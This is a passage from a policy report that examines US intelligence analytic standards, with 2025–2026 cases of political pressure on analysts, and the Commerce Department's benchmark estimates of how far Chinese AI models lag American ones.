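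In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) object to the common assumption that an imperfect technique must be better than none. They want agencies to test methods in experiments and then in real offices. That seems right, particularly because a filled-in table can make a weak judgment look rigorous.

### Can reviewers agree on what good analysis is?

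The ODNI scores finished papers against Directive 203. This can improve analysis only if different reviewers would score the same paper similarly.

For *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues hired fifteen people who had or were studying for advanced degrees, mostly in the humanities. After two hours of training, each graded the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a lightly edited version of the ODNI's scoring guide. Most of the nine tradecraft standards applied, but the researchers left out the one about explaining changes from earlier judgments.

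The study measured agreement between raters on a scale from 0 to 1. A single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.37, which is poor. Averaging three raters raised it to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90. The ODNI already has several people assess each product, so its scores may be fairly consistent. But one manager checking a draft against the directive may reach a different verdict from another.

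Even perfect agreement among raters would not prove that the scores measured good reasoning. Raters complained that the guide rewarded ticking boxes, such as putting assumptions under their own heading. A report that explained a probability badly could lose more points than one that did not explain it at all. For accuracy, the guide gave the most points to judgments with no conditions attached, and the raters did not compare judgments with events. A firm but mistaken claim that China had overtaken the United States in AI could therefore earn full marks on that standard.

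Intelligence officials have had similar worries. CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), a report on an ODNI-sponsored conference, records a fear that the standards had become a box-checking exercise. It also records a complaint that managers often reward analysts for how much they publish rather than for the quality of their work.

### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

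The best evidence on accuracy comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by fifteen government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. In internal drafts, the analysts had given their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two outside experts then determined what had happened.

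In 94 percent of cases the analysts had been on the right side, giving events that happened a probability above 50 percent and those that did not happen 50 percent or less. The researchers also calculated the Brier score, which rewards forecasters for giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The Canadians averaged 0.074. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240.

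The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, especially on difficult or important questions. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their work to several skeptical audiences. Joshua Rovner's oversell model predicts false confidence when a leader wants support for a policy. Both could be right, because an analyst who expects hard questions from every side faces different pressures from one whose boss wants a particular answer.

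The result does not depend much on which forecasts the researchers left out. They excluded about a sixth of the unconditional forecasts because the analysts had used words like "could" without giving a number, and a fifth of the rest because the outcome was unclear. Including either group would have worsened the score only to between 0.09 and 0.10. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) converted words such as "likely" into numbers and again found that the forecasts were accurate but underconfident.

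American forecasts looked much worse in Stastny and Lehner's (2018) *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They took 99 questions from 41 reports in which analysts from several US agencies had agreed on their judgments. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the implied numbers. Stastny and Lehner compared these numbers with prices on an internal prediction market, where intelligence employees bet points on the same questions. The reports were off by 42 percentage points on average and the market by 30. Of the 24 events that the reports seemed to give about a 70 percent chance, only eight happened.

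Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, doubts that this measured the reports at all. The readers had given their own forecasts first, and the probabilities they then inferred from the reports were very similar. Their own forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's, although each reader had worked alone. His objection is persuasive, but it is still worrying that on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people answered, readers of the same report inferred probabilities at least 50 percentage points apart. A president and his defense secretary could disagree that much about the probability a report was meant to convey.

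None of these studies compares American estimates from before and after Directive 203, so they cannot show whether the rules made analysis more accurate. Most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, funded a competition among five university groups to predict world events. The competition identified several ways to improve human forecasts, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*.

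The Canadian record is reason for some trust in careful analysts, but they may not forecast a rival's AI as well. The Canadians mostly predicted political events up to about a year ahead, so they could soon find out whether they had been right. Analysts who judge that a Chinese laboratory has a secret model better than any public one may not learn the truth for years, and by then a president may have acted on their judgment.

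### Are analysts more independent than before?

The ODNI has surveyed analysts about objectivity since 2007. These surveys can reveal problems, as they did at Central Command in 2015. But the results seldom become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether independence has improved. The yearly survey that Congress required by law in December 2025 could help. In July 2025 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, reporting on its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, proposed that every agency send its survey results to the intelligence committees. The surveys would still miss any pressure that analysts don't notice.

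Experiments with expert witnesses suggest that unnoticed bias is hard to remove. Psychologists call the tendency to favor the side that hired you "adversarial allegiance." *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes how Sauerland and colleagues produced it by giving participants letters from either the defense or the prosecution. Neither telling people to consider evidence for and against a witness nor showing them three alternative scenarios removed the bias. Directive 203 relies on similar remedies. Intelligence analysts have more training than these participants, but they also work for the people who read their conclusions.

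Marcoci and colleagues list a 2015 article on the ODNI by John Gentry, a former CIA analyst, among works claiming that the standards added nothing new to existing practice. This view has some historical support. George H. W. Bush issued analytic standards in 1976, the same year he approved Team B, and they did not prevent the mistakes about Iraq. According to CENTRA Technology, those standards became the foundation for Directive 203. The later reforms did add an ombudsman and regular reviews, but those can help only if the people in charge listen.

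### The 2007 estimate on Iran

The strongest example of independence after the reforms is the 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear program. In 2005 the agencies had said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In October 2007 President George W. Bush was still warning that an Iranian bomb could lead to World War III. Meanwhile, analysts had received new intelligence, and officials checked whether Iran had planted it. In December the government published the new estimate's main judgments, beginning with the high-confidence judgment that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program."

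This undercut the president's public case, and Bush later wrote that the estimate had tied his hands on military action. The estimate is good evidence that analysts could contradict a president and get their conclusion published. It is weaker evidence that the new rules were the reason, because after Iraq the agencies had their own reasons to avoid another false alarm. Some critics accused the analysts of trying to prevent a war, but did not prove it. If they were right, the estimate was independent of the White House but not of the analysts' own policy preferences, much like the CIA's work on Sihanoukville.

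The complaint about the wording was more convincing. In a footnote, the drafters defined "nuclear weapons program" as designing and building a weapon, plus secret work on uranium. They excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which was continuing and could one day supply the material for a bomb. Making that material is usually the hardest part of getting a nuclear weapon. Many people who saw only the estimate's first sentence thought the danger was over, although the drafters also wrote that Iran was at least keeping its options open.

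Mike McConnell, the DNI who had issued Directive 203 about six months before the estimate, told senators in February 2008 that with more time he would have presented the judgment differently. The central finding has held up fairly well. International inspectors later concluded that Iran had run an organized weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that only scattered work continued afterwards. Although the drafters had defined their terms and stated their confidence, the first sentence still misled people. Analysts could make the same mistake by announcing that China had halted a military AI project and mentioning only in a footnote that it was still building the computing capacity to restart it.

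## How did the safeguards hold in the United States in 2025 and 2026?

In 2007 the US government published a judgment that undercut the president's case against Iran. In May 2025 it released another unwelcome judgment, about a Venezuelan gang, and eight days later the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) dismissed the two officials who had led the work.

Some safeguards can succeed while others fail in the same case because they protect different things. Some prevent leaders from changing what analysts concluded, while others protect analysts from punishment for their conclusions. It is hardest to protect the candor of analysts who write later papers after seeing what happened to their colleagues.

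### A question worded like a law

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president deport an enemy country's citizens without the usual hearings. It applies only in a declared war, or when a foreign government invades the United States or threatens to. The government last used it in World War II, against Japanese, German and Italian nationals. In early 2025 the Trump administration wanted to use it against Tren de Aragua, a gang that had formed in a Venezuelan prison around 2007. Because the gang is not a government, the administration needed to link it to Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president.

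Days after the inauguration, Trump's adviser Stephen Miller asked whether Maduro's government had directed the gang to invade the United States. Curlee, then in charge of intelligence programs at the National Security Council, passed the question to the National Intelligence Council (NIC). She recalls that the question matched the condition in the 1798 law almost word for word.

The request itself was not improper, since a president who means to rely on a fact should ask whether it is true, and the analysts were free to answer no. But they could also tell from the wording which answer would be useful. A president who wanted emergency powers over AI laboratories could likewise take the wording of a question about China from a law.

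### What the council judged

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) answered no in memos on February 26 and April 7, 2025. The second, *Venezuela* (2025), describes the gang as small, loosely organized cells that mostly commit low-skill crimes. The NIC thought the Venezuelan regime probably tolerated the gang at times, and that some officials might work with it for money. But it judged that the regime probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States.

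One reason was that in 2023 the regime had driven the gang out of the prison that served as its base, although the leaders escaped, possibly with help from low-level officials. The agencies had also not found the messages and payments they would expect if Maduro were giving orders. The NIC correctly counted this missing evidence against a hidden link, which Team B had failed to do when it found no evidence of a Soviet submarine detector.

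The FBI agreed with the main judgment but dissented in part. Its analysts believed that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them to undermine public safety. According to an FBI memo reported by the Latin Times, the bureau based this view on statements from seven detained migrants and held it with "medium" confidence. Most other agencies did not find such claims credible, since people in custody may have reasons to lie.

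The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* that the memo's drafters spent half a page explaining how they had weighed the law enforcement sources. They also listed signs that might change their minds, such as transfers of weapons to the gang. Directive 203 is meant to instill these habits, which the drafters of the 2002 Iraq estimate had mostly lacked.

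### The request to "rethink"

Despite the first memo, Trump proclaimed on March 15 that the gang was acting "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise, of the Maduro regime." The government flew several planeloads of alleged members to a prison in El Salvador before courts intervened. On March 20 *The New York Times* revealed the memo's conclusion, and the next day the Justice Department announced a criminal investigation of the leak.

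Joe Kent, chief of staff to DNI Tulsi Gabbard, then emailed the NIC's acting chair, Michael Collins, and several others. Savage, Barnes and Haberman described the messages in *The New York Times*. On March 24 Kent attached the newspaper's article, told the group to "rethink" the assessment, and asked for a new one by the end of the week that reflected "basic common sense". On April 3 he wrote that the text needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS [the president]".

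CSIS considers the more innocent explanation that officials had interviewed more detained migrants since February, and that policymakers often ask analysts to revisit an old judgment. Kent's defenders said he wanted to show more of what the agencies knew. That could explain the first email, but hardly the second, in which Kent gave a political reason for the edits. In his inquiry into the 2020 election papers, Barry Zulauf had found nobody at the ODNI who reported hearing such a reason.

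Collins kept the judgment, and Curlee writes that he "held firm," but the emails show that he also agreed to produce a second memo and accepted some of Kent's edits. Kent wanted the memo to open with the sanctuary that gang leaders enjoyed in Venezuela, and to say more about President Biden's border policy. Collins seems to have compromised on the presentation. According to Savage and colleagues, Kent was happy with the final version and ordered it declassified.

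Kent had misjudged how the memo would look to outsiders. The Freedom of the Press Foundation requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the ODNI released it on May 5. The foundation's *FOIA win by FPF undermines new DOJ policy on journalists and sources* (2025) noted that the memo contradicted the grounds for the deportations.

### The dismissals

On May 13 Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Each had worked in intelligence for more than 25 years. Gabbard's office said they opposed Trump but gave no examples, according to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (2025). ODNI officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins was "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda, according to Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025).

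An honest estimate can undermine a president's agenda, so that charge does not describe a breach of Directive 203. The complainants would have had to show that Collins let his own politics affect a judgment. The Analytic Ombuds exists partly to investigate such claims, but Gabbard's office cited no finding from it. No inquiry by the ombuds or the inspector general into Kent's emails has become public either.

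The directive probably helped the memo survive by making it hard to discredit. All the agencies, even the FBI, had accepted the main judgment, which also helped because Collins could not easily have reversed it on his own. But the public learned of the memo through a leak, a records request and Kent's mistake, none of which is part of the system for protecting analysis.

The memo did less to restrain the policy. When three Venezuelans challenged the use of the Act in a federal appeals court, government lawyers relied heavily on an FBI report and did not submit the NIC's memo. In *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), the ACLU, which represented the men, asked the judges to consider the memo. The government opposed the request. The court dismissed the case in August 2026 because the men had already been deported, and did not rule on Trump's use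 of the Act, according to ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026).

### What the next analyst learned

After the dismissals, Gabbard moved the NIC from CIA premises to her own headquarters. Axios' *Scoop* reported that she or her deputy, William Ruger, now had to approve every paper the council wrote. One intelligence official said the extra steps had reduced the flow of papers "to a trickle." Gabbard's office replied that such reviews were normal, and that it was checking more thoroughly because the council's former leaders had failed to keep politics out of the work. But a former council member told Axios that he had never heard of so much intervention.

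An extra reviewer may catch a biased paper, but he can also delay an unwelcome one until it no longer matters, without changing a word. Intelligence officials told Axios they feared analysts would start to censor themselves. That would be hard to detect, because an analyst who softens her first draft leaves no earlier version for an investigator to find.

The administration also took away security clearances, which officers need to see the secrets their jobs involve. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials. *The "assault on intelligence" continues*, an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), says they lost them for signing a 2020 letter that attributed news reports about Hunter Biden's laptop to Russian disinformation. Trump had some grounds for resentment, because the signatories had used their reputations as intelligence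 officers to support one side of an election campaign. But they were private citizens by then, and Directive 203 did not apply to them.

In August 2025 Gabbard revoked 37 more clearances, including those of a respected Russia expert and an undercover officer. She accused the group of politicizing intelligence. Curlee notes that an officer who believes a revocation was retaliation for whistleblowing can appeal to a panel, but the agency's head may ignore the panel's findings.

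### The damage to Iran's nuclear sites

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" them. A Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that soon leaked described more limited damage. The agency called its findings preliminary and gave them low confidence, which was sensible because the early evidence was thin.

The White House press secretary called the assessment "flat out wrong." The CIA said Iran's nuclear program had been "severely damaged", which CERL notes was still weaker than Trump's claim. The administration later fired the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Curlee attributes his dismissal to damage assessments that contradicted the president. The motive is hard to prove because a president can replace the head of an intelligence agency without giving a reason.

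The confidence label showed readers how far to trust the assessment, but it did not protect the agency's director, and it could not protect the analysts who wrote it from blame for the leak. Betts thinks that most leaks probably come from the other departments that receive intelligence. If so, analysts may suffer for other people's disclosures.

### The administration's case

Trump and his appointees say they are ending politicization by career officials. Earlier inquiries had found some politicization of this kind. Zulauf reported in 2021 that analysts of China seemed reluctant to let their work support policies they disliked.

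The administration's main evidence is the January 2017 assessment in which the agencies concluded that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election and had come to prefer Trump. John Ratcliffe, who became director of the CIA in 2025, ordered a review of how the agencies had produced it. The reviewers found that analysts had worked on a compressed schedule and that managers had restricted access to the evidence too tightly. Over senior analysts' objections, the agencies' leaders had also insisted on including the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified allegations about Trump by a former British intelligence officer.

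Haste and withheld information had also weakened the Iraq estimate, and leaders who overrule analysts to include a dubious source should expect criticism. Gabbard's office, ODNI, added the story of a senior intelligence official who had spent six years trying to expose what the official considered manipulation (*Russia Hoax Whistleblower Threatened, Multiple Attempts to Report Wrongdoing Were Ignored*, 2025). If the account is accurate, the complaint system failed an official whose complaint would have helped Trump, and both Democrats and Republicans should want it repaired.

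But the reviewers did not dispute the assessment's conclusions about Russia. The Senate Intelligence Committee had already spent two years reviewing the assessment, and no witness reported pressure to politicize the findings. John Durham, a special counsel from Trump's first term, had also examined the agencies' work and made no substantive mention of it in his final report. The evidence therefore supports criticism of how the agencies produced the assessment, but not Ratcliffe's claim that officials had manipulated intelligence "all to get Trump."

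The Justice Department then opened criminal investigations of John Brennan and James Comey, who had led the CIA and the FBI in 2016. A review of this kind could have produced better rules on schedules and sources, but analysts instead learned that an assessment could lead to a criminal investigation eight years later, when a different party was in power.

### Nineteen CIA papers

On February 20, 2026, Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 finished papers. He said they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations, which is the language of Directive 203. The papers had failed a review by the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, the successor to the board that pressed for Team B. Its members included Devin Nunes, who had attacked the agencies' findings on Russia as a congressman, and Katie Miller, Stephen Miller's wife.

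The CIA published redacted versions of only three of the papers, so outsiders cannot judge the other sixteen. *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) examined one of the three, an October 2021 paper on women who recruit for violent white supremacist groups, which concluded that women were taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 an American court sentenced Dallas Humber, a leader of the Terrorgram Collective, to 30 years in prison for crimes that included soliciting murder. She had produced much of the group's propaganda and mentored a teenager who carried out a deadly attack in Slovakia.

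One good prediction does not prove that the paper met every standard, but former officials who read all three papers found no bias or poor tradecraft. They thought the papers simply reflected the priorities of earlier administrations. A government may reasonably stop asking for papers on a subject that no longer interests it, but that is different from declaring the old ones unsound.

The CIA's ombudsman is supposed to review reversals like these, but no findings about them have become public. The episode also shows a weakness in the standards, because a director who dislikes a paper can cite them as his reason for withdrawing it.

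### A warning before the war with Iran

Some analysts still spoke up. Before the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, the NIC judged that even a large-scale American assault was unlikely to remove Iran's military and clerical leaders. *The Washington Post* revealed the report in March. According to Curlee, the regime survived the death of its supreme leader, and the White House seemed surprised by this and by Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers.

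The report is the best evidence that analysts remained candid after the dismissals of 2025. The council had lost its leaders over one unwelcome judgment and still delivered another on a much larger question. But one leaked report cannot show how many others analysts softened, and no safeguard requires a president to read what the NIC sends him. Griffin notes that the administration would not say whether anyone had briefed Trump on the report before he ordered the attack.

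### Cuts to the council

Gabbard announced her resignation in May 2026. Trump chose Bill Pulte, a federal housing regulator with no intelligence experience, as acting DNI. Trump had an argument for shrinking the ODNI, which some Republicans had long considered bloated. But he also told reporters that there were "a lot of people in there that shouldn't be there" (Banco, 2026, *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director*). In another interview, he called acting directors "less shackled."

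In June Pulte removed Ruger and at least 21 of the NIC's career staff, Curlee and Feinberg report. Gabbard had trusted Ruger to police the council's work and had required Ruger's approval before its papers could be published. Accounts of the cuts differ. According to one news report that Griffin cites, Pulte fired six people across the ODNI and sent 45 back to their home agencies. Many of the council's staff were on loan, so some of those Curlee and Feinberg count as dismissed probably still had jobs elsewhere.

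That gives the individuals some protection, but the council still lost their expertise. If the government had wanted an estimate of Chinese AI that summer, it would have had fewer senior specialists to write it and settle disputes between agencies. On July 28 Pulte announced a fifth round of cuts, which he said would leave the staff about 30 percent smaller than a few weeks earlier. *The New York Times* doubted that he had carried out all of the cuts.

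Congress had some leverage. Lawmakers who did not trust Pulte refused to extend Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, for even three weeks, and the law expired. Under pressure from Congress, Trump nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent DNI, but then canceled Clayton's first hearing. The senior Democrats on the intelligence committees could only warn Pulte against making lasting changes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*).

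### Raw reports on China and the 2020 election

On July 16, 2026, Trump said in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The White House released many declassified documents to support the claim. The intelligence agencies had formally concluded that China did not set out to affect the result, and the Associated Press found that the new documents showed the opposite of what Trump claimed.

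The release included a three-page CIA note stating that China's Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat Trump. According to Curlee, the note had no date, serial number or named originating office. It did not describe its sources or use any of the terms analysts use for likelihood. A CIA note on Venezuela in the same release had all of these.

Zulauf's findings about China analysts gave the administration a fair reason to reopen the question. It could have asked a new group of analysts to weigh the old reports and publish their reasoning. Instead, the White House released the reports selectively, putting forward claims that nobody had visibly tested. Ratcliffe had withdrawn CIA papers in February, citing tradecraft standards, and less than five months later the administration promoted a note that broke several of those standards.

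Directive 203 could not prevent this, because it does not bind the White House and presidents may declassify what they like. The agencies' earlier conclusion did survive, and reporters could compare it with the new documents. In a crisis over AI, a president might read out an agent's report of a Chinese breakthrough before analysts had assessed it, and the public would then have no agency conclusion to compare it with.

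### Clayton takes over

The Senate confirmed Clayton on July 28, 2026, by 51 votes to 47, along party lines. Law360's *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton As National Intelligence Chief* reports that at his hearing two weeks earlier he declined to say who won the 2020 election. Griffin argues that this could hardly encourage his employees to tell unwelcome truths. Confirmation acted as a safeguard in that it replaced an acting director whom Trump had chosen without the Senate's consent, but it did not produce a director willing to contradict the president on a matter of public record.

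Clayton's conduct in office has been more reassuring. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that by late October he had disbanded the team Gabbard created to declassify old files. He also stopped a plan for a private dining room that would have displaced the official in charge of the President's Daily Brief. In November, NBC News reported that he was asking some former staff to come back, as quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

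So far he has concentrated on bringing back people who were on loan to the ODNI and had returned to their own agencies. Those who left the government will be harder to rehire. Curlee points out that they would need a new background investigation and polygraph, and would have to apply through a hiring system designed for entry-level applicants.

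## Who measures Chinese and American AI, and how firm are the results?

Even with its staff rebuilt, the National Intelligence Council would need test results as well as secret reports to write a good estimate of Chinese AI. Most of those results come from people who do not have to follow Directive 203.

The intelligence agencies have published little on the subject, and only in general terms. Their yearly threat assessment, released on March 18, 2026, called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI and said it was "driving AI adoption at scale", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Neither phrase specifies how far behind China is, a likelihood or a level of confidence, so nobody could later show that the agencies were wrong. The assessment also barely mentioned AI in election interference and disinformation,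 which intelligence leaders had discussed at length in 2024. The Trump administration had been dismantling efforts to fight misinformation, though analysts may also have had good reasons to drop the topic.

Other assessors are more specific, but each of them can examine only part of the picture.

| Assessor | What it can examine | Does Directive 203 bind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Secret reports, intercepts and satellite images, as well as public tests | Yes |
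| CAISI, a Commerce Department testing center | Chinese models it can download, and some American models with safeguards turned off | No |
| Congressional committees | Testimony, documents and classified briefings | No |
| Think tanks | Public sources and interviews | No |
| Independent evaluators | Released models and commercial satellite images | No |
| AI companies | Their own unreleased models, and attempts by others to copy them | No |

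The directive's standards apply to an outsider's figure only when an intelligence analyst uses it.

The most important public tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The center both measures foreign AI and promotes American AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its duties, which include comparing American systems with those of adversaries, representing US interests abroad, and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The center was renamed after President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

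### From nine tests to eight months

On May 1, 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had published the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so CAISI could run it without the company's help. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI scored it on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five subjects.

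| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (held out) | 79% | 46% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% |
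| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the strongest American model in this comparison. DeepSeek came within seven points of it on six tests and trailed by more than 30 on the other three. Two of those three are held-out tests, whose questions are not public, so a model is unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method called Item Response Theory from people who design exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ:

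Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers of 35 models. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

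The last step converts the difference in scores into a lag in time. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The lag therefore depends on how fast American models were improving as well as on how good DeepSeek V4 is.

CAISI gave DeepSeek's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scores about 800 points, American models gained some 460 points in roughly eight months, so 28 points is only about two weeks of progress at that rate. But the margin does not cover the choice of tests, the biggest source of doubt.

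### How the choice of tests changes the lag

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies released their best models twelve, eight, four and zero months ago. These models score 50, 64, 76 and 85 percent, respectively, on both a public mathematics test and a private programming test. A new Chinese model scores 76 percent in mathematics and 50 percent in programming. If every question is equally difficult, the formula above ranks models by their overall score.

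| Tests counted | Chinese model's overall score | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 76% | 4 months |
| Two mathematics tests, one programming test | 67% | About 7 months |
| One of each | 63% | About 8 months |
| One mathematics test, two programming tests | 59% | About 9½ months |
| Programming only | 50% | 12 months |

The Chinese model is the same in every row. The formula gives it a single ability score for all subjects, so someone has to decide how much each subject counts, and that decision can triple the estimated lag.

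By DeepSeek's own data, DeepSeek V4 was about as good as two American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the lag at eight months. CAISI also reran one of the company's tests, GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced its result, so the difference seems to come mainly from which tests each side counted rather than from false scores.

CAISI's older results are consistent with this. Its December 2025 evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, included GPT-5's scores on four benchmarks that CAISI later used to test DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek V4 beat GPT-5 on all four, by 74 percent to 63 on SWE-Bench Verified and by three to five points on the others. CAISI may have changed its test conditions between the two evaluations, so the small differences mean little. But DeepSeek V4 hardly looks eight months behind on these public tests, and weaker results on other tests must have lowered its overall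 rating to GPT-5's level.

CAISI also weights the five subjects equally. Of the nine tests, one covered cyber, one covered abstract reasoning and three covered mathematics, so the cyber or abstract reasoning test could move the result more than any single mathematics test.

The eight-month figure is still the better measure of general ability. Companies can tune their models to public tests and choose which results to advertise, and a held-out test is the best protection against both. But outsiders can't inspect its questions or check whether they favor the kind of work that American companies train for.

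### Is CAISI biased?

The technology site The Decoder wrote that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It pointed out that CAISI showed a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index showed a roughly constant one.

When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." His statement gave critics a reason for suspicion. An intelligence analyst who mixed a finding with policy advice like this would violate Directive 203, but the directive does not apply to a commerce secretary.

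CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. It also used the settings that DeepSeek recommends. The commitment rules out dropping a test because DeepSeek V4 did well on it, but CAISI could still have favored subjects in which earlier Chinese models had done badly. The 2025 evaluation had already found the largest gaps in software and cyber tasks.

But CAISI has also published findings unfavorable to American companies. For example, DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. No public evidence suggests that anyone altered a score.

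The timing of publication is a more serious problem. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, but that the government then held the results for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) counted only three published assessments of Chinese models and complained of delays lasting weeks or months. An official can mislead the public by holding back a result, even without altering it, much as Richard Grenell's long delay weakened the 2020 election memo.

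### The evaluations of July 2026

CAISI's next estimate of the lag was shorter. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it matched a model only four months older.

China seemed to have gained two months since May. However, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on the private PortBench test, compared with 44 percent for DeepSeek V4, and the two Chinese models were within about two points of each other on the six public tests outside cyber. CAISI had also dropped the abstract reasoning test, on which DeepSeek V4 had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5, and added a new cyber test. These changes probably explain some of the improvement, and Directive 203 would require an intelligence analyst who reported the improvement to say that.

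Later that month, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average, according to TechInformed.

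This comparison has several weaknesses. The agencies ran only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 and estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with safeguards turned off, so ordinary users could not get the same performance. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent here, but CAISI had given it 21 percent on the same benchmark two weeks earlier. These weaknesses are far from enough to explain the 44-point gap.

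Yet Kimi K3 looked far stronger on general tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) noted that it ranked third on an independent index of overall ability, behind two American models. On benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat one of those models on 19 of 35 tests and the other on 12. Two officials could have given a president opposite impressions of Kimi K3 in the same week, both using accurate figures.

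CAISI does not appear to have published another evaluation of a Chinese model between July and early December 2026, although Chinese companies kept releasing new models. By October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on the same independent index, as the South Korean journalist Park (2026) reported.

### Months and percentages

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology site that carried a translation of Remler's report, summarized his estimate as three to 12 months.

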